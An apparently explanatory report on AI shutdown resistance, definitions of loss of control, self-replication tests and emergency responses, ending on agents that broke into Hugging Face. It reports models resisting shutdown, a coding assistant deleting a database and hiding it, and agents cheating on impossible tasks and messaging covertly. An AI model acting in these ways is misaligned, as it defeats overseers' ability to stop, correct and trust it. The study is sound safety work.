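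Thornley argues that such an agent would act as if it couldn't affect when it shuts down, so it wouldn't pay to delay its shutdown. Suppose it will collect 10 coins if it shuts down early and 100 if it shuts down late, and the two are equally likely. It can spend 2 coins to raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90 per cent. An agent that maximises its average number of coins would spend them, because the average would rise from 55 to 89. Thornley's agent compares outcomes only when shutdown comes at the same time in both. Spending the coins would leave it with 8 instead of 10 if it shuts down early and 98 instead of 100 if it shuts down late, so it keeps them.

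Economists commonly object that a series of trades can leave an agent with incomplete preferences paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might then complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it can avoid this loss by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to such a plan irrational, but that doesn't matter to a developer as long as it works.

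The loss in performance is harder to dismiss. Thorstad notes that the agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one even when the long one would let it do vastly more good. A care robot built this way might make no effort to avoid a fall that would end its working life. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because an agent that would make sacrifices to run longer whenever it could do more good would also have a reason to resist shutdown.

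The proposal also covers shutdown better than correction. If people retrained the agent without changing how long it ran, it could still prefer to keep its old goals and might resist, so people would have to switch it off first. The agent could also create other agents that resist shutdown. According to one reply in a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), by Cullen, Garland and colleagues, the preferences alone don't prevent this, but exact copies would be equally neutral about shutdown, and the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing.

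That paper also tests the idea on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In training, the models received less reward the more often they chose runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues then gave them new questions in which they could pay to make an early shutdown less likely. The average probability of doing so fell from 62 to 30 per cent for one model and from 42 to 23 per cent for the other, while both remained almost perfect at picking the best option for a given length. The result is encouraging for a first attempt, but a fully neutral model would never have paid. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions, which is much easier than staying neutral through weeks of work.

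### What current models do when told to stop

Some current models have resisted shutdown in tests. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the United Nations (2026) describes as 40 leading scientists and experts, said in its first report in July 2026 that systems in laboratory settings had overridden their own safety instructions to avoid shutdown (Abdulla, 2026, *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control*).

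Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* re-examined one such test and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that one of thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions in the most comprehensive set of tests he found.

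This is good evidence against a general drive to survive. But a model that resists in order to finish its task is behaving like the coffee robot, which had no such drive either. How dangerous this is depends on whether a clear order reliably overrides the task.

In the latest tests, AI models usually stopped when asked. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven recent models on three collections of software tasks and gave them a way to check that a request to stop was genuine. The models failed to comply 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the collection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7 per cent on one collection.

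The models' stated reasons partly support the view that they were confused. Some thought the request looked suspicious. When told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, the model Kimi K3 replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But confusion about who was asking can't explain every case. In the collection drawn from real developers' conversations, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of those models said they wanted to finish their work. However, the reasons models state may not be their real ones.

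Obedience is also risky if a model can't tell who is giving the order. With no way to check, Fable 5 ignored 23 per cent of genuine requests in one collection but fell for only one of 32 fake ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4 per cent of the genuine requests but stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, so anyone able to put a message in its files could have switched it off.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models comply with a request, not whether models try to prevent one. An agent that persuaded its operator not to make a request would get a perfect score. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to testing prevention, because some of its tasks let a model interfere with shutdown controls. Other tasks let it take resources or use similar shortcuts. Ten models took such shortcuts in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 trials, and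 two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. Blocking every permitted way to finish the task raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

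## What must be in place before people lose control of an AI system?

A model that ignores an order to stop during a test is still under control, because the testers can end the test. Whether a similar refusal outside the laboratory would count as a loss of control depends partly on the definition, and the main policy documents define the term differently.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared many of these definitions. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities both came out of broad international consultations. RAND, an American research institute, wrote about loss of control for emergency planners. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act tells developers which risks to assess. In 2025, these four differed as follows:

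| Document | What people lose | Can they regain it? | Which AI systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Possibly | General-purpose models |
| International AI Safety Report | Anyone's control over the system | No clear path | General-purpose systems |
| Singapore Consensus | Human control over the system | No clear path | Advanced systems, such as AGI |
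| RAND | Oversight good enough to constrain the system | Not specified | Autonomous, general-purpose systems |

Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions, and the company restores it the next day. Under a literal reading of the EU Code, this is a loss of control, because the company couldn't reliably direct the agent. The Safety Report doesn't count it as one, because the company easily regained control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, since the Code lists loss of control among risks with a significant impact on the EU market. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, covering any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

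Researchers also disagree about how capable the AI must be. Some use "loss of control" only for systems more intelligent than people, while Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". His definition seems better, because a mediocre system could do great harm if it ran something vital.

Oversight is also different from control. An engineer who watches everything an AI system does but can't stop it has oversight without control, while one who has a working off switch but never looks at the screen won't know when to use it. RAND's definition also requires "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences", so it leaves out a system that escapes supervision but could do little harm.

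For most purposes, the best definition of losing control is that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be very difficult or impossible. This definition excludes the deleted database but includes disasters from which people eventually recover.

### Active and passive loss

The Safety Report distinguishes two ways of losing control. In an active loss, the AI system undermines human control, for example by hiding its actions or disabling its off switch. In a passive loss, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, and the system doesn't have to resist anyone. The head of the research group would lose control passively if she stopped reading her email agent's reports.

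Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) point out in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that an active loss need not be deliberate. An agent that writes thousands of routine log entries may unintentionally bury the one its supervisor needs to see. Making AI systems more obedient would help prevent active loss, but it may make passive loss more likely, since people have less reason to watch a system that never disobeys.

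### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Stix and colleagues also searched 130 works on AI risk and found 40 disaster scenarios that fitted the EU Code, the Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus or the Senate bill. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost.

They rate each scenario on two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and any process it has started. For example, switching off an AI system that has released a virus doesn't stop the virus.

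They then distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

The border between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion. In 2011, the US government treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted this figure for inflation. All 12 scenarios cost more:

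| Scenario | Estimated cost | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | Strict |
| AI releases a virus that kills 25 to 35 per cent of people | $120 trillion | Bounded |
| People shut down a runaway automated economy and suffer decades of hardship | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Bounded |
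| A security AI locks administrators out of vital systems | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
| Military AI systems draw the US and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
| AI systems that run power grids impose blackouts | $2.26 trillion | Bounded |
| Email assistants make people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Bounded |
| AI hacks into financial systems and steals money | $3 billion | Bounded |

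These estimates are very rough. For the security AI, Stix and colleagues calculated what Hurricanes Sandy and Maria would have cost if each had struck the whole United States. More seriously, they acknowledge using the same dollar figure for severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore lies on a diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information. The chart can't represent severe but brief harm, such as an AI system wrecking a stock market within a minute before being shut down, or a minor nuisance that nobody can ever remove.

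Stix and colleagues infer from the chart that "loss of control" doesn't refer to mere deviations. But people who write about catastrophes tend to describe severe events, so the absence of minor ones is weak evidence of what the term should mean. The email scenario also fits the term poorly, because no system in it escapes anyone's control and the problem is that its designers failed to ask how the product made people feel.

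The three degrees are still useful because they call for different responses. A company can learn from a deviation and carry on, which nobody could do after a strict loss.

### Capability, access and a trigger

A *capability* is something an AI system can do under ideal conditions, and a *propensity* is something it tends to do in ordinary use. Both affect the risk of losing control, but Stix and colleagues found no agreement on which capabilities that would require, how strong they must be, or how several weaker ones might combine. For instance, researchers disagree about whether a system would need to be able to copy itself.

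Stix and colleagues therefore recommend starting with three things that people can decide without settling those questions:

- The **deployment context** is the system's task together with its setting. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less risky than one that helps the same army choose targets.
- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world, such as an email account or an internet connection.
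- **Permissions** are authorisations to use those affordances. A system may be able to reach a social media site and read it, for example, but have no permission to post.

A context is high-stakes if failures there would be severe and could set off further failures before anyone had time to react. Examples include power grids, military operations and AI research. In any context, Stix and colleagues advise giving a system only the affordances and permissions it needs for its task.

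When people deny an agent permission to do something, the protection depends on how they enforce it. If a company only tells an agent not to change a database, the agent still has the access to do so. Withholding the database password makes the company much less reliant on the agent's obedience.

Stix and colleagues use the term *state of vulnerability* for a situation in which an AI system has, or could get for itself, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People can create this state by giving a system too much access, or the system can create it by exploiting security flaws.

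The *catalyst* is the thing that goes wrong. It may be misalignment or a malfunction, in which the system fails without having a wrong goal. For example, when users asked some early language models about one very rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead.

### A maintenance agent at a power company

Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to plan maintenance in a region that draws 2,000 megawatts. At first, the agent reads sensor data and writes a weekly list of repairs for an engineer to check. It may know enough to black out the region, but it can only write lists, so if it makes a mistake, a crew wastes a morning.

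The company then lets the agent book crews. Crews can't safely work on a live line, so the company later connects the agent to the remote switches and has the control room approve each switching operation. After a year without an accident, the approvals look like a waste of time, so the company drops them and lets the agent update the software in the switches. The engineers who knew how to restore the grid by hand retire, and nobody replaces them. The agent is no more capable than it was in its first week, but the company is now in a state of vulnerability.

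Either catalyst, misalignment or malfunction, could now cause a blackout. If the company trained the agent to minimise equipment failures, a misaligned agent might switch equipment off because it fails less often when it isn't running. If a faulty sensor reported dead lines as live, the agent might switch off the last line supplying a city.

The degree of loss would depend largely on how long the blackout lasted. Stix and colleagues put the cost of a long blackout at $10,000 to $15,000 for each megawatt-hour of electricity people go without. At the lower figure, a blackout of the whole region would cost $20 million an hour and pass the $1.4 billion threshold after 70 hours. If staff could still work the switches from the control room, they might restore power within an hour, and the event would be a deviation. If the agent's software update had locked them out, they might have to visit every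 substation, and the event could become a bounded loss.

Suppose instead that the company switches the agent off within a minute, but the grid takes four days to restart. This isn't a loss of control by the Safety Report's definition, because the company regains control of the agent at once, but it is a bounded loss by the cost measure.

The company could have prevented all this without giving up the agent. Grid operators commonly plan for the loss of any one major line, so a separate device that the agent couldn't reprogram might allow only one line out of service at a time. The agent could still do most of its work, though a few jobs would take longer.

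### Is a loss of control only a matter of time?

Stix and colleagues think society will very likely face a loss-of-control threat at some point. They expect AI systems to become more capable, and competition to push people into giving these systems more access, until society reaches a state of vulnerability. After that, they argue, society stays safe only if no catalyst ever occurs. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of their report, adds that even perfectly aligned systems would need to be free of dangerous unknown failures for as long as they were in service, a standard no complex technology has met.

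This argument gets some support from the way repeated risks add up. If the chance of a loss of control is 1 per cent each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent over a century and more than 99 per cent over five centuries. But this assumes that the risk never falls. If it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every ten years, the chance of ever losing control is only about 18 per cent. A probability of a catalyst that falls fast enough would therefore probably keep society safe, although Stix and colleagues write as if only a zero probability could.

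Most malfunctions also do little harm, as with the language models that explained the wrong word. Malfunctions lead to a loss of control only in a state of vulnerability, so the argument depends heavily on society entering that state and staying there. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a related point about catastrophes, arguing that evidence of an initial failure doesn't show that the harm would spread, that safeguards would fail or that people would be unable to recover. Complex software always has faults, but this supports only the first step, the initial failure.

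The report recommends using layers of safeguards to keep any loss of control "suspended" indefinitely, but it defines a suspended loss as one that will happen later. If the safeguards worked indefinitely, the loss would never happen, and the report considers that outcome highly improbable.

The claim is fairly convincing for the smallest bounded losses. If thousands of companies give AI systems access to vital equipment, at least one failure over the next few decades will probably cost more than $1.4 billion. A three-day regional blackout would be enough. The argument gives much less reason to expect a strict loss.

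### When the controllers fail

Stix and colleagues consider a loss of control implausible without a malfunction, a term they use broadly to include misalignment. Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, gives safety engineers reason to doubt this. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen when nobody keeps a system within safe limits. That can happen even if every part works as its designers intended.

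The model comes with a method of analysis, STPA, which Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply to AI. The analyst looks for four kinds of unsafe command, including the failure to give one. At the power company, the control room could:

- fail to stop the agent when it should;
- stop the agent when it shouldn't, such as while it is moving a hospital to a backup line;
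- stop it too late; or
- pause it for an hour when the fault will last all day.

The analyst then asks why each of these might happen. Many of the causes that Barrett and colleagues list are misjudgments by the people in charge. They may overrate the system and rely on it in a storm unlike any it has dealt with before. They may underrate it and use safeguards designed for a weaker system. They may also misjudge its goals because their tests couldn't distinguish the intended goal from a similar one.

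Even people who understand the system well may refuse to switch it off when they know they should, because the company can't operate without it. They may also take a year without accidents as proof that a safeguard was unnecessary, as the power company did with its approvals.

Leveson observed that controls often decay in this way until an event exposes the weakness. After the accident, organisations tend to address that event instead of the decisions that made it dangerous. The power company might replace the faulty sensor and leave the agent in charge of the switches. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a review of every significant change. Before the company gave up the approvals, reviewers could have asked who would restore the grid by hand.

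The analysis also includes a case in which disobedience is safer. The agent might refuse to switch on a line because it knows a crew is still working there. This refusal saves lives, but under a literal reading of the EU Code, it means the company can't reliably direct the agent.

Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple arrangement, in which people directly supervise a system that contains AI. They tried their list on one invented case, an intelligence agency's agent that searches chats for bomb threats, and didn't compare it with other methods. A company can use the list to find weaknesses, but not to estimate how likely each one is to cause a loss of control.

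### Seven indicators and five warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, want people to notice a loss of control before it is complete. They borrow a method from Cold War intelligence analysts, who decided in advance which signs might precede an attack, such as a build-up of military equipment, and then watched for them. They propose seven indicators for AI:

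- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, tools or help that nobody authorised.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that gave the right results in training but gives wrong ones in new situations.
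- **Drift:** gradually becoming less aligned during use.

Five warning levels, above a level 0 for normal operation, show how far the evidence has gone:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Indicators appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several studies find the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern |
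| 4 | Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, and there is strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and harm is large and hard to contain |

A single event can be hard to place on this scale. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that deleted a database in 2025 and then covered up the damage. They call the incident isolated, which suggests level 2. But they also find three indicators in it, along with concealment and harm, which are signs of level 4.

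The levels also depend on the number of incidents, which can rise even as AI systems become safer. If companies use ten times as many agents, and each agent is one-fifth as likely to cause an incident, the number of incidents doubles.

All seven indicators describe the behaviour of AI systems, so they can miss a passive loss of control. The power company might have seen none of them in the months when it dropped the approvals and lost its engineers. It would have learned more from regular drills that took the agent offline and timed how long staff needed to restore a line by hand.

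## Can people still stop AI systems that act in many environments at once?

The power company could take its agent offline for a drill because the agent worked on one grid with one control room. Other agents work in thousands of places, each with a different owner. Suppose a software firm sells an agent that handles purchasing for 2,000 businesses, from bakeries to hospitals. It reads their invoices, emails their suppliers and pays their bills. Each business is a separate environment, a setting where the agent can observe and act.

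### From a trial to 2,000 businesses

The firm first tries the agent in 50 businesses, where it makes no serious mistakes. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure justify 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. The true rate could therefore still be as high as 6 per cent, and the firm would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be equally confident that it is below one in a thousand. These figures hold only if later customers resemble the ones in the trial. A later customer might, for example, have a supplier who hides instructions to the agent in an invoice, which the agent may never have dealt with before.

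An AI system may also misjudge whether it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a model that tried to attack real people during a security test. When they recreated the test in simulation, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model seems to know it is in a simulation.

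If the purchasing agent's true failure rate is one in a thousand per business each year, and failures are independent, the chance that all 2,000 businesses get through the year without one is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 86 per cent. To reduce it to 1 per cent, the firm would need a failure rate of about one in 200,000. Some real rates are far higher. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a test that Järviniemi and colleagues investigated. At that rate, 23 runs would be enough for an 86 per cent chance of at least one. But the test was a hacking exercise, which is more likely to lead to unsanctioned actions than paying invoices is.

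The failures may not be independent, because every copy of the agent uses the same model. If the copies only fail together, the chance of any failure in a given year is one in a thousand, but it would hit all 2,000 businesses at once. The average number of failures is two a year in both cases, though independent failures at least give people practice at dealing with them.

A failure also doesn't have to lead to a loss of control, because staff may catch it before it spreads. If they catch 95 per cent of failures in time, the chance that at least one gets past them falls from 86 per cent to about 10 per cent.

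### Who can switch it off?

No single party can see and stop everything the purchasing agent does. One company trained the model, the software firm built the agent around it, a cloud provider runs the servers, and each business decides which accounts the agent may use. A business can see its own payments but not those of other businesses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split in products that let businesses build their own agents. The platform can't foresee every use, the business can't inspect the model, and neither fully controls what the other contributes.

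Legal authority is also divided among countries. If a business in Leeds has an agent that pays a fraudulent supplier in Lyon through a bank in Dublin, a British court can order the business to disconnect the agent, but the money is already in another country. Kolt (2026) adds in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents aren't legal persons, and that it is hard to hold the people who deploy them liable for what the agents do autonomously.

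Such agents are already common. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62 per cent of 1,993 respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. Some firms were giving agents money to spend by July 2026, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026).

Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. The developers of 20 agents documented a way to pause or stop them. Four agents that acted autonomously had no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms let customers stop only all of their agents together. Staufer and colleagues also looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, 240 items in total, and found nothing public for 135. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on outside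 testing for 23. Only four agents had published evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

An empty entry means only that Staufer and colleagues found nothing public, so some developers may do more testing than they disclose. But a business can't rely on tests it has never seen to know whether it can stop an agent in an emergency.

### When agents interact and people depend on them

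Suppose the price of syringes rises slightly, and one hospital's AI purchasing agent orders extra before the price rises further. Other agents detect the increase and do the same, which pushes the price up more, and within minutes they have bought several months' supply. Each agent did roughly what its owner would have wanted, and stopping one of them would leave the rest buying. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls such a spiral a cascade event and compares it to a stock market flash crash.

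Agents from different firms may also share a flaw. Nearly all the agents in the index relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A fault in one of these could appear in many products on the same day, although a single update could also fix it in all of them.

The longer people use an agent, the more it costs to stop it. Suppose the purchasing agent has a fault with a 1 per cent chance of causing £500 million of harm, or £5 million on average, and the firm could repair it by pausing the agent for a day. In the first month, staff can still place orders by hand, so a pause costs each business £500, or £1 million in total, and is clearly worth it. Two years later, those staff have left and a pause costs each business £5,000. The total is now £10 million, which is more than the average harm from the fault, so by the same reasoning it is better to leave the faulty agent running.

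### Can AI systems copy themselves?

The purchasing agent runs only where businesses install it. An AI system that could copy itself to other computers would be harder to stop, because people would have to disable every copy. AISI tracks this ability with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of skills an AI system would need to copy itself, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of these tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

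AISI adds that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up a copy and keep it running. AISI's tests are simplified, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60 per cent chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. AISI therefore treats failure on the tests as evidence that a model can't copy itself, but doesn't treat success as proof that it can. A model that can copy itself also won't necessarily try to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

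These figures are from 2025. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues) reported that several models, one of them small enough to run on a single chip, had completed the whole process on deliberately weak test machines. Some models can therefore now complete the later steps, at least on weakly defended machines. Most companies defend their networks better, so AISI's caveat still matters.

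Copying wouldn't by itself make a system unstoppable, because people might remove copies faster than the system made them. If each copy makes 1.2 more on average before someone removes it, ten copies become about 62 after ten rounds. If quicker removal cuts the average to 0.8, about one is left. But a single surviving copy can start the spread again, as with a disease.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

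Gruetzemacher's framework covers what to do once prevention has failed. He adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition of a loss of control, which in the 2026 edition requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The whole framework depends on that distinction, because people need a plan for responding if they can still regain control, but only earlier preparation could have helped if they can't.

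Preparation can let people regain control that they would otherwise lose for good. If a hostile AI system controlled all of a power grid's switches, people might never regain control of the grid. If they had installed shutdown switches that only a person on site could work, they could regain it, though doing so would cause a blackout. Gruetzemacher calls such preparation *resilience*. It aims to use physical limits that even a very intelligent system can't get around, so that nobody has to outwit it.

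Gruetzemacher divides the extremely damaging cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental loss of control, no AI system is working against people, and the trouble stops once they break the connection that feeds it. The syringe spiral would end if the market closed for ten minutes. Such cases call for *circuit breakers*, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors have a similar emergency shutdown. An adversarial system adapts to people's actions, so he recommends *escalation*. Officials take increasingly severe steps, each with approval from a higher level, and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

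Both kinds of response come in three classes of severity:

| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0: affects at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
| 1: restricts important infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and separation of national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power |
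| 2: shuts down vital infrastructure widely | Shutdowns across several countries | Cutting power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Automatic breakers suit the lower classes much better than the highest. If 100 sites each have a breaker that gives one false alarm every 1,000 days, a false alarm will occur at one of them about every ten days. That is a nuisance if the breaker pauses purchasing for a few minutes, but a disaster if it blacks out a region. Gruetzemacher accepts this and would leave nearly all Class 2 decisions to the highest political authorities.

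A response then has two stages. *Containment* stops the system from acting freely, and *neutralisation* removes the threat before people restore what they shut down. If they restore it too soon, the system can act freely again. After the syringe spiral, neutralisation might only require limiting how much each agent can order. A hostile system, however, might leave dormant copies behind or persuade someone to let it out. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted safe mode and keeping them there until people have checked them.

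The framework's main weakness is that it sets aside how to detect an incident and verify what it is. If hundreds of purchasing agents suddenly start paying an unknown supplier, the cause may be a bug, a thief or an AI system with aims of its own. A circuit breaker is a good first response in every case, but people need to know the cause before they can decide whether to reset it or escalate. Finding the cause may be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need for any international response.

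Gruetzemacher also wants governments to prepare for the side effects of their response by securing supplies of food, medicine and backup power. This would save lives in a shutdown and make officials more willing to order one in time. Similarly, if the 2,000 businesses each kept someone who could place orders by hand, a pause would again cost £1 million instead of £10 million, and the firm would have no reason to leave a faulty agent running.

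### RAND's three last resorts

The highest class of response may not currently be possible. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He looked for measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly and alone, and assessed three.

One option for stopping an AI system that acts in many environments at once is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work, partly because data centers shield the computers inside them. The pulse could wreck the power grids that people depend on, including the people fighting the AI system. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate.

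The second option is to shut down the internet. No single party controls it, and its designers built it to keep working when parts fail, so a complete shutdown is probably infeasible. Even a partial shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety and industry, and it would only slow the AI system's spread. People would still have to remove the copies, and organise that work without the internet.

The third option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue system needs or to find and destroy it. This would do less damage than the other two if it worked, but such programs don't exist yet and might themselves escape control. Tight restrictions would reduce that danger but could leave the programs too weak to stop the rogue system.

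Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He calls his analysis preliminary, and he deliberately left out measures that several countries take together and local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. He thinks local measures would probably be better wherever people can identify the target. So his paper gives strong reasons not to let an AI system spread around the world, but it doesn't show that people couldn't stop one that still depended on a few known buildings.

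### Chips, signatures and expiring permits

The most capable AI systems now depend on a fairly small number of data centres. According to The Next Web's summary of the UN panel's July report, the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers, and China has roughly 15 per cent. Data centres are large buildings that need a very large electricity supply, and their owners can't move them quickly.

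Large models also need scarce hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers set during training, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter needs one byte. Loading it would take at least 13 high-end AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so it couldn't run unnoticed on an ordinary office computer. Governments could track these chips by monitoring sales and building location checks into the hardware.

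This gives the governments of the United States and China a good deal of power to stop AI systems, provided that they cooperate. If the United States alone shut down its data centres, a system with copies in China could keep running. Shutting down data centres could also disrupt hospitals and banks, which may rely on services that run there.

Another approach is to control what agents can do, wherever they run, but website operators often cannot tell whether a visitor is a person or an AI agent. Of the 30 agents in the index, only seven published stable details that websites could use to identify them, and six presented themselves as ordinary browsers. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which let websites verify that the requests came from it.

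Suppose banks accepted payment orders from AI agents only with such a signature and a permit that expired after an hour. If the purchasing agent went wrong, whoever issued the permits could stop renewing them. Within an hour, no copy in any of the 2,000 businesses could pay anyone, and nobody would need to find the copies or get into the servers. A breakdown at the issuer would also stop the payments, which is safer than letting them continue unchecked but would leave 2,000 businesses unable to pay their bills.

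Permits work well for agents that identify themselves, but an agent that wanted to avoid control could pose as a human customer, as some products already do for more innocent reasons. To stop it, banks and websites would have to demand proof of identity from everyone. Banks often do already, but many websites don't, and some people have good reasons to stay anonymous.

### When anyone can run the model

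Stopping an AI system is harder if it runs on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model can withdraw or repair it for every user at once, but nobody can recall an open model after its release. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals and switch off other safeguards, and that developers can't patch the copies people already have. AISI also found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

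Smaller hardware needs would weaken control over chips in the same way. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the best small model that Air and colleagues tested, takes up 27 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and fits on a single AI chip. At half a byte per parameter, it would fit on some gaming graphics cards. A government couldn't inspect every home that has one of these cards, even if it could inspect every large data centre in the country.

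For now, a small model is usually less capable than a large one from the same year, and the largest open models need many chips. But AISI notes that the cost of reaching a given level of ability has fallen quickly, so hardware limits delay the spread of a dangerous ability more than they prevent it.

Defences at the target of an attack stay effective for longer because they don't depend on who built the AI system or where it runs. A bank that rejects unsigned payment orders also rejects those sent by open models. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post about a RAND proposal to protect infrastructure in this way, makes the same point about much more capable systems. But these defences take time to build. If a bank starts work when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability and takes a year to finish, open models may have had that ability for five months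 or more by the time the defence is ready.

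## How much control over AI systems has been lost so far?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had no time to prepare. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, so outsiders had not had a chance to study what it could do. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models.

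### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must break into practice software in a specified way and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran its models with fewer safeguards than its customers get to find out how capable they were. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

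Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up. Some of those stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in the process found a way to leave messages for one another.

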